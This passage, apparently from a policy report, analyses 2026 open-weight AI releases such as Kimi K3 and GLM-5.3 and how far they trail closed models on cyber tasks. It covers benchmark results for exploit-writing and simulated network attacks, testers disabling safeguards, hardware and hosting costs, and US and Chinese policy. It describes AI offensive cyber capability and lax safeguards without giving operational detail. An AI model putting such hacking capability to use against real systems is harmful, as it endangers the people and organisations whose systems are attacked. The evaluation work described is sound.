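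UK AISI and its research partners found that filtering harmful text out of the training data could make models more than ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as defences added later. But in October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering open-weight protein models' training data was effective and selective, but its effects didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning.

### How soon other developers catch up

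The gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough estimate of how long a company with a leading closed model could help by withholding its weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. UK AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks, then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

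Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the general capability gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch's separate cyber index to assess GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

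| Source | Open-weight model | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
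| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General index | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days |

UK AISI summarises its 2026 results as open-weight models trailing closed ones by four to seven months. That range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, while Barry put it six to seven months behind.

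The general gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that some private testers use outside hosts to run open-weight models, which may lower the models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

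It isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025, but warned that open-weight models might not match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models, citing tighter US rules on renting advanced chips in Asia and new defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, doesn't fit that forecast very well, although a chip shortage may take longer to have an effect.

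A delay of a few months can give defenders time to find many vulnerabilities, but perhaps not to fix them all. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model appeared about five months later. Few of these are known to have been patched, which suggests that fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them.

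A company that competes mainly with other open-weight developers has less time. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026. Kimi K3 did better in British and American tests in July, and Z.AI published the weights of the stronger GLM-5.3 on 28 August. If Moonshot had planned to hold back K3's weights for six months, the effective delay would have been at most 43 days, assuming Z.AI kept to its schedule. A 43-day delay would have left 49% of systems unpatched on the 60-day curve, compared with 83% after the actual delay of 11 days.

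### What the Kimi K3 test found

Stock prices fell on the news about Kimi K3 because the model appeared to narrow America's technological lead, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access without a licence.

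The British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They used ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

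| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was the best open-weight model these testers had assessed, but it was far behind the leading closed models at hacking. The alarm about its cyber capabilities went beyond the evidence. Investors still had reason to worry, because American companies can lose customers to a cheap model even if it isn't good at writing exploits.

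K3 may be more dangerous than these results suggest. A model that could build a full exploit for 7% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. The way Moonshot hosted K3 also limited which tests the institutes could run, and K3's overall cyber rating relied on ExploitBench alone. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It completed one network attack, from which the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access.

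This was a useful result from a short hosted stage because it reached the public while Moonshot could still have changed its mind. The reassurance was brief, because 36 days after the assessment Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could build full exploits.

### Hardware as a separate brake

Even after a delay ends and people can get the weights, hardware limits who can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to GZERO Media, and Webster and Xu put its published files at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. At the usual 16 bits, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes, so Moonshot had already compressed it considerably.

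Nvidia's Rubin AI chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will have 144, according to Tom's Hardware. The table shows how many of each chip it would take just to hold the weights. Running the model takes extra memory, especially for long inputs. The size of the 2-bit version of K3 is calculated, as no such file has been published.

| Model | Size of the weights | Nvidia Rubin chips | Huawei Ascend 950DT chips |
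|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,560 GB | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 at 2 bits per parameter | 700 GB | 3 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3, uncompressed | 1,508 GB | 6 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3, most heavily compressed | 217 GB | 1 | 2 |

Heavy compression usually makes a model somewhat worse, so the smallest version may not be as good at hacking as the one outsiders tested. Even so, quantised versions can reduce the hardware needed to run the model from a small server to a single chip.

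People who can't buy the hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model. UK AISI estimated from developers' advertised prices that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, the cost would deter almost nobody. But hosting companies can keep logs and ban customers, so high hardware costs may reduce harm more by pushing people towards these supervised services than by stopping them altogether. People who rent chips and install the model themselves avoid much of that supervision.

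Kimi K3's licence makes the hosts easier to identify. A company with annual revenue above $20 million must sign an agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to the model. Webster and Xu say almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this limit. Companies can still run K3 for their own purposes without an agreement, so the clause gives Moonshot no control over private use.

Hardware costs also hold back defenders. A large bank can run K3 on its own servers to test its network, while a small hospital probably can't.

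### Does each release add enough risk to matter?

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of the marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that critics should compare what people can do with an open model with what they could already do using existing technology, such as search engines. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish how much risk open models added.

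The evidence on cyberattacks is better now because testers can run old and new models on the same tasks and measure the difference. But benchmark scores are still hard to translate into estimates of harm. A model that builds twice as many exploits might lead to twice as many successful attacks, or to hardly any more if criminals already have plenty of stolen passwords.

The main objection is that small increases add up. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in June 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, and Z.AI reported 54% for GLM-5.3 in August. The increases from one model to the next were 8 and 22 points, but over the whole period the score more than doubled. If a rule allowed any model that was at most 10% more dangerous than the best one already available, ten releases at the limit would raise the permitted level to 2.6 times the starting level. DeepSeek's lowest level has a similar weakness.

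Measuring against a fixed baseline would show the total increase, but withholding one model would still do little if people can already download a comparable one. The marginal comparison, with models already available, is therefore the right one for predicting the effect of a single release. It is a poor guide for a government, or for a group of companies that could all agree to wait, because they can influence which models are available.

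The comparison also depends on which models count as already available. A developer that uses the most capable hosted models as its baseline will underestimate how much releasing its weights adds to the risk of harm, because hosted models come with monitoring and filters.

### Who would gain from restrictions?

In their July 2026 letter, the more than 70 companies acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that to detect and simulate attacks, defenders need models comparable to the attackers', CBS News reported. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument, since closed models had refused to help with its investigation. But the companies were arguing against a ban, and their argument is weaker against a delay of a few weeks in which defenders already have hosted access. The defenders who would lose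 out are those who weren't invited or can't send their data to another company.

GZERO Media also describes a letter from over 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. This is probably the same letter with an earlier count of signatories. The companies argued that a ban would weaken competition and leave a few single points of failure. GZERO Media notes that Microsoft and Nvidia benefit from open models because these increase demand for their cloud services and chips.

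Anthropic's warning after GLM-5.3 was more about safeguards than openness. Fasano and colleagues judged that the model's lax safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Stronger safeguards wouldn't last long in published weights, so a developer that took this warning seriously might also have to withhold the weights.

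Smaller companies suspect that restrictions would mostly protect the largest ones. A coalition of 200 technology companies argued that limiting access to open-weight models would weaken US start-ups without stopping the models from spreading, according to The Week's *AI: China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future*. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure start-up Particle, said that regulation would be "great for Anthropic" because everyone would have to buy from it. A short delay that applied to every developer would hurt start-ups much less than a ban, since they could still use the previous open-weight model while they waited.

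Other critics worry that restrictions would help foreign competitors. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says developers increasingly start with Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights irregularly. It proposes giving AI labs the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. The evaluations would have to be able to override the schedule, or the labs would be under pressure to publish whatever was ready by the deadline.

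### What governments have done

In 2024, the US government considered requiring staged release, in which developers would widen access over time as they evaluated the effects of earlier stages. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, included this requirement among the possible restrictions on weights in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NTIA compared restricting weights with monitoring the risks so that officials could respond, and with accepting or promoting openness.

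Anthony Barrett's public comment, which NTIA cites, gives a possible rule. A developer would offer controlled access first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period and the developer was confident enough in its risk management. The difficulty is deciding how long that period should be.

NTIA warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive talent and investment abroad. It also pointed out that a rule based on model size would miss some serious harms, because people make abusive sexual images with models well below the 10-billion-parameter threshold it was considering. It added that the risks would persist despite US restrictions if other capable countries didn't adopt similar ones. That point is stronger now that the leading open-weight models come from China. NTIA favoured openness with monitoring, according to the Center for Cybersecurity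 Policy's *NTIA report reveals support for open AI models*.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that White House officials told American companies on 4 August that the programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* takes a similar position, arguing that developers should reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

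The government still hadn't published the programme's framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). CAISI tested GLM-5.3 despite the exemption, but its September assessment came after the weights were public. By November the administration was considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*), but it had not restricted the Chinese developers. Disclosure might discourage a company such as Airbnb from using Qwen, but it would not affect an attacker.

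Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Webster and Xu, also thinks it is unclear whether courts would allow a ban on downloads, because downloading weights might count as an exempt transfer of information. The government would have a stronger legal case for restricting Kimi K3's hosts, because their agreements with Moonshot are clearly business transactions. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they target the right chokepoints.

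China may restrict the export of model weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft controls from October 2026 that cover any model that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The controls would not cover access through APIs and apps, so the largest Chinese models could remain available to foreign users only as hosted services unless officials approved the release of their weights.

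Developers had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on 16 October, before the rules were final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. If the final rules hold back the strongest Chinese models, American companies that withhold their weights will probably get a longer effective delay without changing anything.
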